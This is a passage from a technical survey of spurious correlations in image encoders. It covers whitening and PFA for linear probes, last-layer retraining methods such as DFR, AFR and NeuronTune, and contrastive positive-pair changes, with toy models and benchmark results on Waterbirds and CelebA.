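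| Butterfly sketch | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Clock (wrong) |

A clock photo shares its class with the clock sketches and its style with the butterfly photos, so its score is α − β. The head gets every conflicting image wrong. A max-margin head fitted on the same two groups has the same decision boundary. Keeping three or four features makes no difference, because the two labelled groups have the same value in the mixed direction.

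The distances between groups explain the result. With two labelled groups, the head assigns each image to the nearer one. With three features, a clock photo is 1.41 from the butterfly photos and 1.55 from the clock sketches, so the head labels it a butterfly. When both labelled groups were sketches, a photo's style moved it equally far from both and did not affect which was nearer.

Cai and colleagues' condition for label propagation also compared α with β. Transfer from sketches to photos did not need α to be larger than β, but with these labels, whether α is larger determines the outcome.

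### When augmentations change the class more easily

The formulas for the connection strengths give

$$\alpha-\beta = 2(\rho'-\gamma')(\alpha'-\beta')$$

As in the formula for α − γ, the first bracket is normally positive, so which of α and β is larger depends on whether a single augmentation is more likely to change only the attribute or only the class. In the clock example, an augmentation changes only the style 9.6% of the time and only the class 13.0% of the time, so α is smaller than β.

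The same ordering is plausible for objects on backgrounds. A small crop of a waterbird photograph may miss the bird and keep the water. This hides the class but not the attribute, because the same crop could come from a photograph of a landbird on water. The reverse is rare, since most crops that contain the bird also contain some background.

The guarantee from Shen and colleagues does not rule this out. It requires α′ and β′ to be larger than γ′ but does not compare them with each other, so it covers the shift from sketches to photos but not the shift from agreeing to conflicting groups. Their estimates of the connections do not show consistently which is larger, since α was larger than β on Living-17 but the order on DomainNet depended on the classifier. Neither dataset has an attribute like the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

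### Rare groups and missing groups

In Waterbirds the conflicting groups are rare but not missing, and make up 5% of the training images. If a share $c$ of each class's labels comes from its conflicting group, a clock photo's score becomes

$$(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)+c\,(\rho-\gamma)$$

With the strengths above, this is −0.02 when $c$ is 5% and +0.01 when it is 10%. The class-mean head therefore classifies clock photos correctly only when more than about one label in twelve is conflicting.

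A hard-margin head, which must classify every labelled image correctly, needs much less conflicting data. In this noise-free example, one labelled image from each conflicting group would force it to use the class coordinate, and it would then get every image right. It can fail only if a conflicting group is missing from the labelled data, or if the data are noisy enough for the head to fit the few conflicting images without using the class coordinate.

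Regularisation also matters, because a penalty on large weights can lead to a head that misclassifies a few images. As the penalty on a logistic-regression probe grows, the probe's weights become proportional to the difference between the class means. With balanced classes, a very strongly penalised probe therefore behaves like the class-mean head and fails at 5%.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, used real encoders to compare the effects of rare and missing groups. They fitted linear probes on frozen features from CLIP and from SigLIP 2, a newer encoder also trained contrastively on images and captions. One task was Waterbirds, and the other was classifying people by gender in composite images that mostly placed women in kitchens and men on construction sites. They fitted each probe once on labelled images that included 5% conflicting images and once on labelled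 images with none, and tested both versions on the same balanced set.

| Task | Encoder | Worst-group accuracy, 5% conflicting | Worst-group accuracy, none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | CLIP | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Waterbirds | SigLIP 2 | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Gender | CLIP | 23.4% | 5.3% |
| Gender | SigLIP 2 | 32.3% | 9.3% |

Without conflicting labels, all four probes score far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must be predicting the wrong class from the background. For CLIP on Waterbirds, the average accuracy over the four groups was 62.4%, which would fit a head that is almost always right on the agreeing groups and right about a quarter of the time on the conflicting ones. The failure is less complete than in the clock example, presumably because real images vary within each group.

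### Background directions in image-text encoders

Zaazou and Thomas suggest that these encoders are vulnerable because they represent a scene as roughly the sum of its object and its background. To measure this, they made 300,000 composites by pasting objects onto random backgrounds, then computed the cosine similarity between each composite's representation and the sum of the representations of the object alone and the background alone. With a medium-sized vision transformer, the similarity averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP. It averaged 0.72 to 0.75 for encoders trained with class labels, and 0.66 for DINOv2, which trains on images without captions or labels.

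A perfect sum would be a version of the clock example with only class and attribute directions and no mixed direction. Such a representation is ideal for transfer from sketches to photos, because the class direction is the same in both styles. But it also contains a clean background direction, which a head can learn to use when the labels correlate with the background.

The scores probably overstate how additive the representations are, because Zaazou and Thomas did not subtract the average representation before scoring. They note that image embeddings from these encoders lie in a narrow cone. If any two images had a cosine similarity of 0.7, even three unrelated images would score 0.76. Some of the difference between the encoders' scores could therefore reflect differences in the width of their cones.

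The proposed fix, background-invariant anchor pre-training, uses additivity. It pastes one object onto many random backgrounds and averages the representations, so that the object's part remains and the backgrounds average to something unrelated to the class. It then fine-tunes the encoder to map the object to this average, called the anchor, on any background. On Waterbirds, with no conflicting labels, a linear probe on the resulting features reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.8% with CLIP and 92.7% with SigLIP 2.

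Part of this gain came from the extra images. Fine-tuning on the same composites with ordinary class labels raised worst-group accuracy to 71.4% and 76.8%. The pre-training images also came from the same collections of birds and scenes as Waterbirds. The gain over the original encoders was still more than 10 points on natural photographs of birds from CounterAnimal, a dataset of animals in usual and unusual surroundings.

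An ablation shows that invariance to backgrounds alone is not enough. Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two random vectors at right angles, one for each class. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on synthetic images similar to the training composites but only 11.7% on real-world images. Unlike the random vectors, the averaged anchors preserve detail about the objects.

The method needs at least rough object outlines, and by design it makes the encoder worse at recognising backgrounds. It also can't help when the spurious attribute is part of the object, as gender is in CelebA.

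### Why a max-margin probe favours high-variance directions

A linear probe may rely on the attribute even if class and attribute predict the labels equally well. Suppose a class feature takes the values 1 and −1 and an attribute feature takes the values 5 and −5. Either feature separates the classes in the groups where the two agree. To score every image in these groups at least 1 on the correct side, the probe needs a weight of 1 on the class feature or 0.2 on the attribute feature. The squared weights are 1 and 0.04.

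A max-margin head has the smallest sum of squared weights that meets this requirement, so it relies mostly on the larger feature. Here the weights are 1/26 on the class and 5/26 on the attribute. A conflicting image then scores 1/26 − 25/26, or about −0.92, so the head misclassifies it by a margin almost as large as the one by which it correctly classifies agreeing images.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derived this preference for any centred representation. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along its $k$-th principal direction, and let $v_k$ be the head's weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance 1. The corresponding weight on the original representation is $v_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, so a max-margin head minimises

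$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

subject to every labelled image having a score of at least 1 for its own class. The same effect on the score costs less in a direction with a large variance. The result applies to an ordinary logistic-regression probe as well, since on separable data its weights approach the max-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. With a larger penalty, the same sum appears in the loss and again favours high-variance directions.

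Gradient descent strengthens the preference if training stops early. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, calculated how the weights of a linear model with squared loss change during training. If the weights start at zero, then by time $s$ the weight on a principal direction with variance $\lambda_k$ has reached a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_k s}$ of its final value. When the weight on a direction with variance 25 has reached 92% of its final value, the weight on a direction with variance 1 has reached only about 10%.

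Whitening sets every $\lambda_k$ to 1, so the sum becomes $\sum_k v_k^2$ and no longer depends on the variances. Holstege and colleagues show that the whitened max-margin head minimises the average squared score of the training images while keeping every score at 1 or more. This discourages scores that are larger than necessary. A head that relies on the attribute tends to give high scores to agreeing images and low scores to conflicting ones, whereas a head that relies on the class can give every image about the same score.

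This helps only if the labelled images distinguish the class from the attribute. If they are all clock sketches and butterfly photos, class and attribute always change together. A head that uses the class then scores the same as one that uses the attribute, and whitening these images does not reveal which feature is correct.

### A synthetic test of whitening

Holstege and colleagues tested this with 1,000 artificial training examples. Each has a core feature near 1 or −1, depending on its class, and a spurious feature near 5 or −5, depending on its attribute. Class and attribute agree in about 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. Each example also has many noise features, which together form a vector with a typical length of 20.

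The head can use the noise to fit the roughly 100 conflicting examples with small weights. When there are many more noise features than examples, each example has an almost unique noise pattern. Raising one example's score by 1 through its own pattern adds about 1/400 to the squared weights, so doing this for all 100 adds about 0.25. Using the core feature alone would require a squared weight of 1. The head can therefore reduce its total squared weight by relying partly on the attribute and memorising the exceptions. The memorised patterns do not recur in new examples, so they do not help at test time.

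The ordinary probe's accuracy on the conflicting test groups fell as the number of noise features grew. With whitening, overall and worst-group accuracy were nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples. When there were more noise features than examples, whitening still did much better than the ordinary probe.

When noise features outnumber examples, a theorem gives the limits of the whitened head's weights as both numbers grow. With the test's settings, these weights are about 0.973 for the core feature and 0.004 for the spurious one. The spurious feature has a scale of 5, so its effect on the score is only 0.021. A conflicting test example therefore scores about 0.95 on average, close to the 0.99 for an agreeing one.

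The theorem also shows that whitening makes scores much noisier when noise features only slightly outnumber examples. With twice as many noise features as examples, the noise changes the score of a new example by about 0.1 (one standard deviation). With only 1% more noise features than examples, the change is about 1, as large as the score itself, because some directions then have almost no variance in the training data and whitening greatly magnifies them. Holstege and colleagues avoid most of this problem with a shrinkage estimate of the covariance matrix, which adjusts each variance before the rescaling.

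### Whitening on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

For the two image benchmarks, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each benchmark's labels, then fitted a new logistic-regression probe on its final features. They estimated the whitening from the training images and chose the penalty by class-balanced accuracy on a validation set with the same spurious correlation, so neither step used group labels.

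On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with no preprocessing and by 23.6 points compared with standardisation, which rescales each feature separately but leaves the correlations between them. Standardisation was therefore about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. Whitening also improved worst-group accuracy significantly on CelebA. On both datasets, it raised the average over equally weighted groups, so losses in other groups did not outweigh the gains.

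Holstege and colleagues measured the variance of the representation along each head's direction. As the derivation predicts, the heads pointed largely along the directions with the highest variance without preprocessing, and along directions with much less variance after whitening.

MultiNLI is a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of negation words, which are more common in contradictions. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening again moved the head away from high-variance directions but had no significant effect on worst-group accuracy. They suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need it to recognise what follows from a sentence.

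None of these results comes from a frozen contrastive encoder. The appendix adds a vision transformer pre-trained with DINO, a self-supervised method without negative pairs. The results were mostly similar, though whitening was no better than standardisation on CelebA. But Holstege and colleagues also fine-tuned this encoder with labels, for 120 epochs on Waterbirds and 60 on CelebA. Fine-tuning on correlated labels could have increased the variance along the background or gender direction, so whitening may not help as much on features from contrastive training alone.

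The closest evidence for contrastive encoders comes from changing the training rather than the head. In *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) found that encoders that do badly on rare groups rely on a few dominant directions early in training. They added a term to the training objective that encourages equal variance in all directions. This consistently improved robustness and transfer with SimCLR and SimSiam, without requiring labels or group information.

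### Does high variance mean spurious?

Whitening helps only if the spurious attribute has more variance than the class, an assumption that Holstege and colleagues list as a limitation. Other work suggests that this assumption often fails. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite pattern in encoders trained on several kinds of data, such as images and text, where task-relevant information is concentrated in a small subspace and noise and spurious correlations occupy most of the other dimensions. If so, whitening could amplify the spurious correlations, because it gives every direction equal weight.

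The same direction can also carry information about both the class and a spurious attribute. *BiasFlow* (2026) tested three penalties for reducing a network's reliance on spurious attributes in CelebA. The one that penalises the share of the representation's total variance along an estimated attribute direction was the most effective at removing the measured bias, but it also removed information about the class. Across five training methods, worst-group accuracy was between 0.6% and 46.7% with this penalty, compared with 61.1% to 82.8% with a penalty that removed attribute differences within each class. These figures come from a single random seed, but the gap is large for every method.

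Unlike this penalty, whitening rescales every direction and removes none, so a head can still use whatever information the attribute direction contains. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat "the spurious direction" as separate from the class.

Concentrating the variance in fewer directions seems to make the problem worse. *Self supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (Park, 2024) made features more redundant by increasing the correlations between them. Accuracy on conflicting images quickly declined, while accuracy on agreeing images stayed fairly high. This fits the idea that a few dominant directions often carry the spurious attribute, but it does not show that equalising the variance across directions would restore the class information.

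### Whitening and PFA have opposite effects

PFA gives more weight to high-variance directions, and it improved accuracy on unseen breeds in experiments by HaoChen and colleagues, who suggest that these directions tend to carry information more robustly. Whitening gives these directions less weight, and it improved accuracy on Waterbirds. In the clock example, either method can help, because the directions that compete with the class differ between the two sets of labels.

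Let $\lambda_{\text{class}}=0.50$, $\lambda_{\text{attribute}}=0.60$ and $\lambda_{\text{mixed}}=0.30$ be the eigenvalues. With PFA's power $t$ and all four features, a clock photo scores

$$\tfrac12\big(\lambda_{\text{class}}^t-\lambda_{\text{mixed}}^t\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\tfrac12\big(\lambda_{\text{class}}^t-\lambda_{\text{attribute}}^t\big)$$

The first formula applies when the labels cover both kinds of sketch, and the second when they cover only the agreeing groups. Setting $t=0$ is the same as whitening the representation and using a class-mean head, although PFA allows only $t\ge1$. The table shows a clock photo's score as a percentage of a clock sketch's, so a negative number means a wrong prediction. In the last column, 5% of the labels come from the conflicting groups, as in Waterbirds.

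| $t$ | Only sketches labelled | Only agreeing groups labelled | 5% conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −25% | 9% | 14% |
| 0 (whitening) | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 1 (class means) | 25% | −9% | −4% |
| 2 | 47% | −18% | −13% |

Raising $t$ makes predictions on the photos more robust when only sketches have labels, but it makes wrong predictions more confident when the labels cover only agreeing groups. Whitening removes the preference for style, but without conflicting labels the head cannot choose between clock and butterfly. If 5% of the labelled images are conflicting, they are enough for the head to give the right answer after whitening. A negative power goes further than whitening and favours low-variance directions, so the head classifies the conflicting photos correctly but no longer transfers from sketches.

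The zeros in the whitening row are a small case of a general result. Wadia and colleagues consider whitening the training and test images together when there are at least as many features as images. This makes all the images orthogonal, so no test image resembles one training image more than another. They prove that if a network's first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction, its predictions on the test images then contain no information about their labels. The clock example has four features and four groups, and whitening likewise makes different groups equally unrelated.

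The loss from whitening is smaller in practice, because probes usually have more labelled images than features. Wadia and colleagues expect whitening to have little effect on generalisation when images far outnumber features. In that case, it does not change the best fit of an unpenalised linear model with squared error, but it can still change a probe trained with a penalty or early stopping.

The trade-off also depends on the relative sizes of α, β and γ. The class eigenvalue exceeds the mixed one by 2(α − γ) and the attribute one by 2(α − β). If α is larger than both β and γ, a higher $t$ helps with either set of labels, and whitening removes a useful preference for the class. The two sets of labels require opposite choices only when α lies between β and γ, as it does here.

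The result also depends on which images are used to estimate the covariance matrix. The table uses PFA's version, estimated from unlabelled images in which all four groups are equally common. Holstege and colleagues instead estimate it from the labelled training set, where class and attribute are correlated. In the noise-free clock example with 5% conflicting labels, their version also removes that correlation, and clock photos get the same score as clock sketches. But if the labels cover only two groups, the labelled data vary in just one direction, so whitening leaves the head unchanged. Clock photos then score 25% when only sketches have labels and −9% when only the agreeing groups do. Whitening with the labelled set's covariance therefore cannot make up for a complete lack of conflicting labels.

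The trade-off is so far only a prediction of the four-group model. HaoChen and colleagues tested only $t=1$ and $t=2$, and only on unseen subclasses. Holstege and colleagues tested whitening only with labels that covered every group, and did not compare it with PFA. A direct test would be to pre-train one contrastive encoder on images of all four Waterbirds groups, then fit heads with several values of $t$, first on birds over land alone and then on the two agreeing groups. If the model is right and the background connects images more strongly than the class does, the value of $t$ that works best for birds over water should do worst on the conflicting groups.

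## Retraining the probe on balanced or shifted data

When a probe fails on some groups, either the encoder has lost the class information or the probe isn't using it. To find out which, one can freeze the encoder, train a new probe with labels from those groups, and measure how much accuracy recovers.

Whether retraining the probe helps depends on which labels it is trained on. The table shows three choices of labels, applied to the hypothetical layouts of Brittanys, Persians, Bulldogs and Tabbies.

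| Layout | Source labels: target accuracy | Target labels: target accuracy | Labels for all four groups: worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Displaced | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Flipped | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the flipped layout, a linear head fitted only on Bulldogs and Tabbies classifies all of them correctly but gets every Brittany and Persian wrong. We need labels for all four groups to see that no single line classifies them all correctly.

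High accuracy after retraining means that the information was linearly available, but a head trained on source labels might not have found it. Retraining also uses target labels, which are missing in the transfer setting. PFA's 17-point gain on Living-17 is stronger evidence in this respect because PFA needed no target labels. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, since the information may be gone, it may require a nonlinear head, or the new head may have had too few labels to find it.

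### Eight encoders with two heads each

Shi and colleagues used this test to compare eight training methods. Three were self-supervised (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL, another method without negative pairs). Four were autoencoders, which learn by compressing an image and reconstructing it, and the last was ordinary supervised training. Each frozen encoder got one head fitted on source labels, $c_S$, and one fitted on target labels, $c_T$. If $A_S$ and $A_T$ are accuracy on source and target test images, the usual drop in accuracy splits into two parts:

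$$A_S(c_S)-A_T(c_S)=\underbrace{A_T(c_T)-A_T(c_S)}_{\text{linear head bias}}+\underbrace{A_S(c_S)-A_T(c_T)}_{\text{shift sensitivity}}$$

The first part is what retraining the head recovers, and the second is what remains.

Two of the datasets, MNIST-CIFAR and CdSprites, are synthetic. Each MNIST-CIFAR image joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a plane. In the source, 0 always comes with a car and 1 with a plane, while the target pairs them at random. CdSprites contains coloured shapes whose colour predicts the shape in the source but not in the target. The two realistic datasets are Camelyon17, whose target is tissue images from a new hospital, and FMoW, which contains satellite images from different regions. For these two, the target head was trained on 10% of the target images and tested on the rest.

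The table shows average target accuracy for each family of methods. For FMoW it is the accuracy in the worst region. The source-head figures are the target-head accuracy minus the linear head bias.

| Task | Head's labels | Self-supervised | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, car or plane | Source | 51.3% | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| | Target | 86.1% | 79.9% | 51.5% |
| CdSprites, shape | Source | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.3% |
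| | Target | 82.7% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| Camelyon17 | Source | 81.0% | 55.2% | 79.4% |
| | Target | 89.8% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| FMoW | Source | 22.3% | 15.5% | 28.7% |
| | Target | 29.6% | 22.8% | 35.6% |

On the synthetic datasets, every encoder family performs at chance with a source-trained head, so an ordinary probe can't distinguish them. Retraining the head on target labels shows that the self-supervised encoders kept most of the information about the photographs and the supervised encoder kept almost none. In supervised training, the digit already predicts the label perfectly, so the encoder doesn't need to learn about cars. Self-supervised training matches augmented copies of individual images, and the photograph helps with that too. Contrastive encoders can still drop features, however, as in the RandBit experiments.

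On Camelyon17, retraining the probe raised the autoencoders from near chance to the level of supervised training. On FMoW, it raised all three families by about seven points and left their ranking unchanged.

Shi and colleagues then subsampled the source images of both realistic datasets so that the hospital or region correlated with the label. With a head trained on target data, accuracy was as follows.

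| Dataset | Correlation | Self-supervised | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.5 | 85.7% | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 1 | 80.9% | 83.1% | 73.4% |
| FMoW | 0.5 | 30.0% | 20.5% | 32.3% |
| FMoW | 1 | 26.9% | 18.3% | 25.7% |

At perfect correlation, the self-supervised methods overtook supervised training on FMoW, but by only 1.2 points. The averages also combine very different results. On Camelyon17 at perfect correlation, SimCLR reached 85.8% but BYOL only 74.8%, barely above supervised training. On CdSprites, the self-supervised advantage disappeared at correlations of 0.75 or lower, because a retrained head could identify shapes perfectly with either type of encoder.

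Shi and colleagues also emphasise that supervised training is more sensitive to the shift, with a shift sensitivity of 37.7 points on FMoW against 9.1 for the self-supervised methods and 5.0 for the autoencoders. But a weak encoder can have low shift sensitivity because it has little accuracy to lose. The supervised encoder had a source accuracy of about 73%, compared with 39% for the self-supervised methods and 28% for the autoencoders, and it was still the most accurate on the target.

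### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned the test into a method called deep feature reweighting, or DFR. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the ordinary, imbalanced training set, without group labels.
2. Discard its head and freeze the encoder.
3. Take held-out images with group labels, keep all of the smallest group, and draw equally many at random from each other group.
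4. Standardise the features and fit a logistic-regression head on this balanced set. An L1 penalty sets the weights of many irrelevant features to zero.
5. Repeat with ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. These results are about as good as those of Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the worst group's loss and needs a group label for every training image.

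The penalty matters because the head has 2,048 features and each balanced Waterbirds set has only about 500 images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7%.

Kirichenko and colleagues showed more directly that the network had learned to recognise the birds by training one on Waterbirds with every conflicting image removed. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images but 94.0% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 94.7% for a network trained on balanced data.

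Retraining the head works better on images that the encoder was not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the encoder's own training images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%. It was 89.0% when they removed the blond men from the encoder's training data and used them only for the head. An encoder fits its training images so closely that their features differ from those of new images in the same group, so a head fitted to the training images is slightly wrong for new ones. For a rare group, a few labeled images can therefore improve accuracy more when they are reserved for the head than when they are used to train the encoder.

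### Retraining with fewer group labels

DFR requires someone to know what the spurious attribute is and to label it. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, instead uses the network's own errors to guess which images are conflicting. It trains the network on 80% of the training set and refits the head on the other 20%, giving image $i$ the weight

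$$\mu_i\;\propto\;\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of images in that class. The constant $\gamma$ (unrelated to the connection strength) controls how much extra weight poorly predicted images get. With $\gamma=4.4$, an image with $\hat p_i=0.1$ gets about 34 times the weight of an image in the same class with $\hat p_i=0.9$. On Waterbirds, this setting gave the four groups total weights of 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%, close to balance. A second penalty keeps the new head near the old one.

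AFR fits the head without group labels but uses some to tune its settings. On Waterbirds, five labelled examples were nearly enough for this tuning, whereas DFR overfitted to the same five and did worse than the original network.

On CelebA, AFR reached 82.0%. No value of $\gamma$ balanced the groups, partly because the second-worst group has 14 times as many images as the worst and receives most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose weights from the predictions and class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. With true group-balanced weights, the same procedure reached 86%, so most of the shortfall came from missing group information rather than the encoder.

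NeuronTune, introduced by Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, looks for unreliable features instead of unusual images. For feature $i$ and class $y$, it computes

$$\delta_i^y=\text{median activation on misclassified images}-\text{median activation on correctly classified images}$$

using the absolute size of each activation. A positive value means that the feature is typically more active when the network gets the class wrong. NeuronTune sets all such features to zero and refits the head. It chooses between models using the sum of the absolute values of $\delta_i^y$, so even the tuning needs no group labels.

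Partly suppressing a feature doesn't help. On CelebA, NeuronTune's worst-group accuracy was 73.0% with the features unchanged, 71.5% with them reduced to a fifth of their strength, and 87.3% with them removed completely. Presumably the new head can undo a partial reduction by using larger weights.

| Method | Group labels for fitting | Group labels for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
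| Group DRO | Whole training set | Validation set | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | Validation set | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| AFR | None | Validation set, or a few examples | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| NeuronTune, head fitted on training images | None | None | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| NeuronTune, head fitted on half the validation set | None | None | 92.5% | 87.3% |

A method that needs no group labels may still need images from the conflicting groups. The Waterbirds validation set contains many more of these images than the training set because it has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in each class. When Zheng and colleagues used training images to find the unreliable features, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.2% to 78.0% on Waterbirds and from 83.1% to 58.5% on CelebA. They suggest that the network has memorised patterns in its training set, so it would make few informative errors there.

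*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about this whole family of methods. Its evidence suggests that they work because the held-out set usually has a better balance of groups than the training set. The paper also tests a more complex explanation, based on the geometry of trained representations and the solutions that gradient descent tends to find, and rejects it.

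*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) proposes SELF, which refits the head on held-out images where the network's predictions differ from those of an earlier version. SELF performed nearly as well as DFR with no group labels and less than 3% of the held-out class labels. However, Zheng and colleagues list SELF among the methods that use group labels to select models.

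### Where retraining the last layer falls short

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do.

| Group | Original head | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
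| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one where the original head was least accurate, and accuracy on that group rose by 21 points after retraining. But the retrained head is least accurate on a different group, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense, the lowest accuracy of any group, rose by only 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

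They then examined individual features using maps of the image regions that activate them. Some features responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, and DFR handled both kinds well. Others responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one, and DFR kept using some of these. A linear head can subtract the patch's contribution to a feature if that contribution is fixed, but it can't recover lesion information from a feature that stops responding to the lesion when a patch is present.

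This evidence is limited because activation maps may be inaccurate, as Le and colleagues acknowledge, and the malignant images with patches were artificial. The balanced set also had only 60 images per group, so some of the remaining error could come from having too few labels.

Other experiments show more clearly that the encoder is the problem in some cases, such as when the class correlates perfectly with a very easy feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained supervised networks on images like those in MNIST-CIFAR. When digit and photograph matched in 95% or 99% of training images, a retrained head recovered the photograph's class almost as well as a network trained on the photographs alone. When they always matched, a retrained head did no better than it did on features from a network trained only on digits, which gave 61.4%. Shi and colleagues' supervised encoder also failed when the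 two always matched. Even 1% of conflicting images can therefore make a large difference to what a supervised encoder learns.

Retraining the probe can also fall short when the network has had too little pre-training. Without ImageNet pre-training, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to only 53.9%, probably because the training set is too small to learn good features from scratch. On CelebA, which is much larger, DFR reached 85.0% without pre-training.

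The information may also be in the network but not in its last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found that networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers. Fitting the head on selected features from all the layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. So a new encoder isn't always necessary when a last-layer test fails, although no choice of layers helps if the whole network has merged two groups.

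Retraining the probe may also do little to change what a network relies on most. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. When the two conflicted, a standard ImageNet network chose the shape 21% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34% by refitting only the head on images with altered textures, while training the whole network on such images gave 81%.

### How much the encoder matters

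If retrained heads are limited by their encoders, better encoders should give better results. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) tested this by applying DFR to many networks, including 78 each for Waterbirds and CelebA. On three of the four image datasets, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with the network's ordinary average accuracy. The best results were 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, well above the original DFR results. On FMoW, however, the best was 50.6%, so a balanced head does not make up for features that are poor for the task.

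Waterbirds is an easy test of an encoder. With a retrained head, a large network pre-trained on a bigger version of ImageNet got 94.0% before the network itself had trained on any Waterbirds images, and 94.3% afterwards. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features.

They also compared ways of pre-training a ResNet-50. Supervised pre-training was best overall, with SimCLR and two other self-supervised methods close behind. But they fine-tuned all the networks with labels before applying DFR. The main DFR, AFR and NeuronTune results on Waterbirds and CelebA also come from fine-tuned networks, so Shi and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence about frozen contrastive encoders. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening can also improve DFR.

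Results for group DRO show why the retraining test can't measure transferability. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After DFR, the two were almost equal, at 90.0% and 91.1%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mainly improves the head.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) complicates this conclusion. It used group DRO to change only the representation and kept an ordinary head. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% to 73.8% on Waterbirds and from 39.6% to 47.0% on CelebA, although DFR raised it further. Both results can be true if group DRO adds little class information but rearranges the features so that an ordinary head uses the right ones. The retraining test would not detect this improvement, because a new head can be fitted to the information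 in either arrangement. The improvement would help someone who has only source labels, but group DRO itself needs labels for every group.

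## Changing augmentations, positive pairs and training data

A new head can only use information the encoder has kept, and most ways of retraining the head need labelled images from the groups that fail. The alternative is to change how the encoder is trained. In the four-group model, α is the connection between images that share a class but not an attribute. A head trained on sketches works on photos when α exceeds γ, and a head trained on the agreeing groups works on the conflicting ones when α exceeds β. Most proposed fixes therefore try to raise α.

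### Pairing images across groups

The most direct way to raise α is to form positive pairs from different images of the same class. Suppose a share $p$ of the positive pairs consists of two random images of one class, whatever their attributes, while the rest come from ordinary augmentation. In the four-group model, the connection strengths become

$$\rho\to(1-p)\rho+\tfrac p2,\qquad \alpha\to(1-p)\alpha+\tfrac p2,\qquad \beta\to(1-p)\beta,\qquad \gamma\to(1-p)\gamma$$

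In the relabelled clock graph (α = 0.05, γ = 0.15), where a head trained on sketches misclassified every photo, α exceeds γ once $p$ is above 1/6. In the original clock graph, α equals β when $p$ is 1/11, or one pair in eleven. At any higher $p$, a head trained on the agreeing groups classifies the conflicting ones correctly.

Pairing images of the same class from different groups requires knowing the class of both images. If only the sketches have labels, nobody can deliberately pair a clock sketch with a clock photo. The idea suits datasets like Waterbirds, where every group has some labels. It may also help when several source groups have labels and a new group differs from them in a similar way to how they differ from each other.

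In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked on the second kind of problem. They trained networks on labelled images in several styles, without any images, labelled or not, in the test style. This setting is harder than the one in HaoChen and colleagues' theorem.

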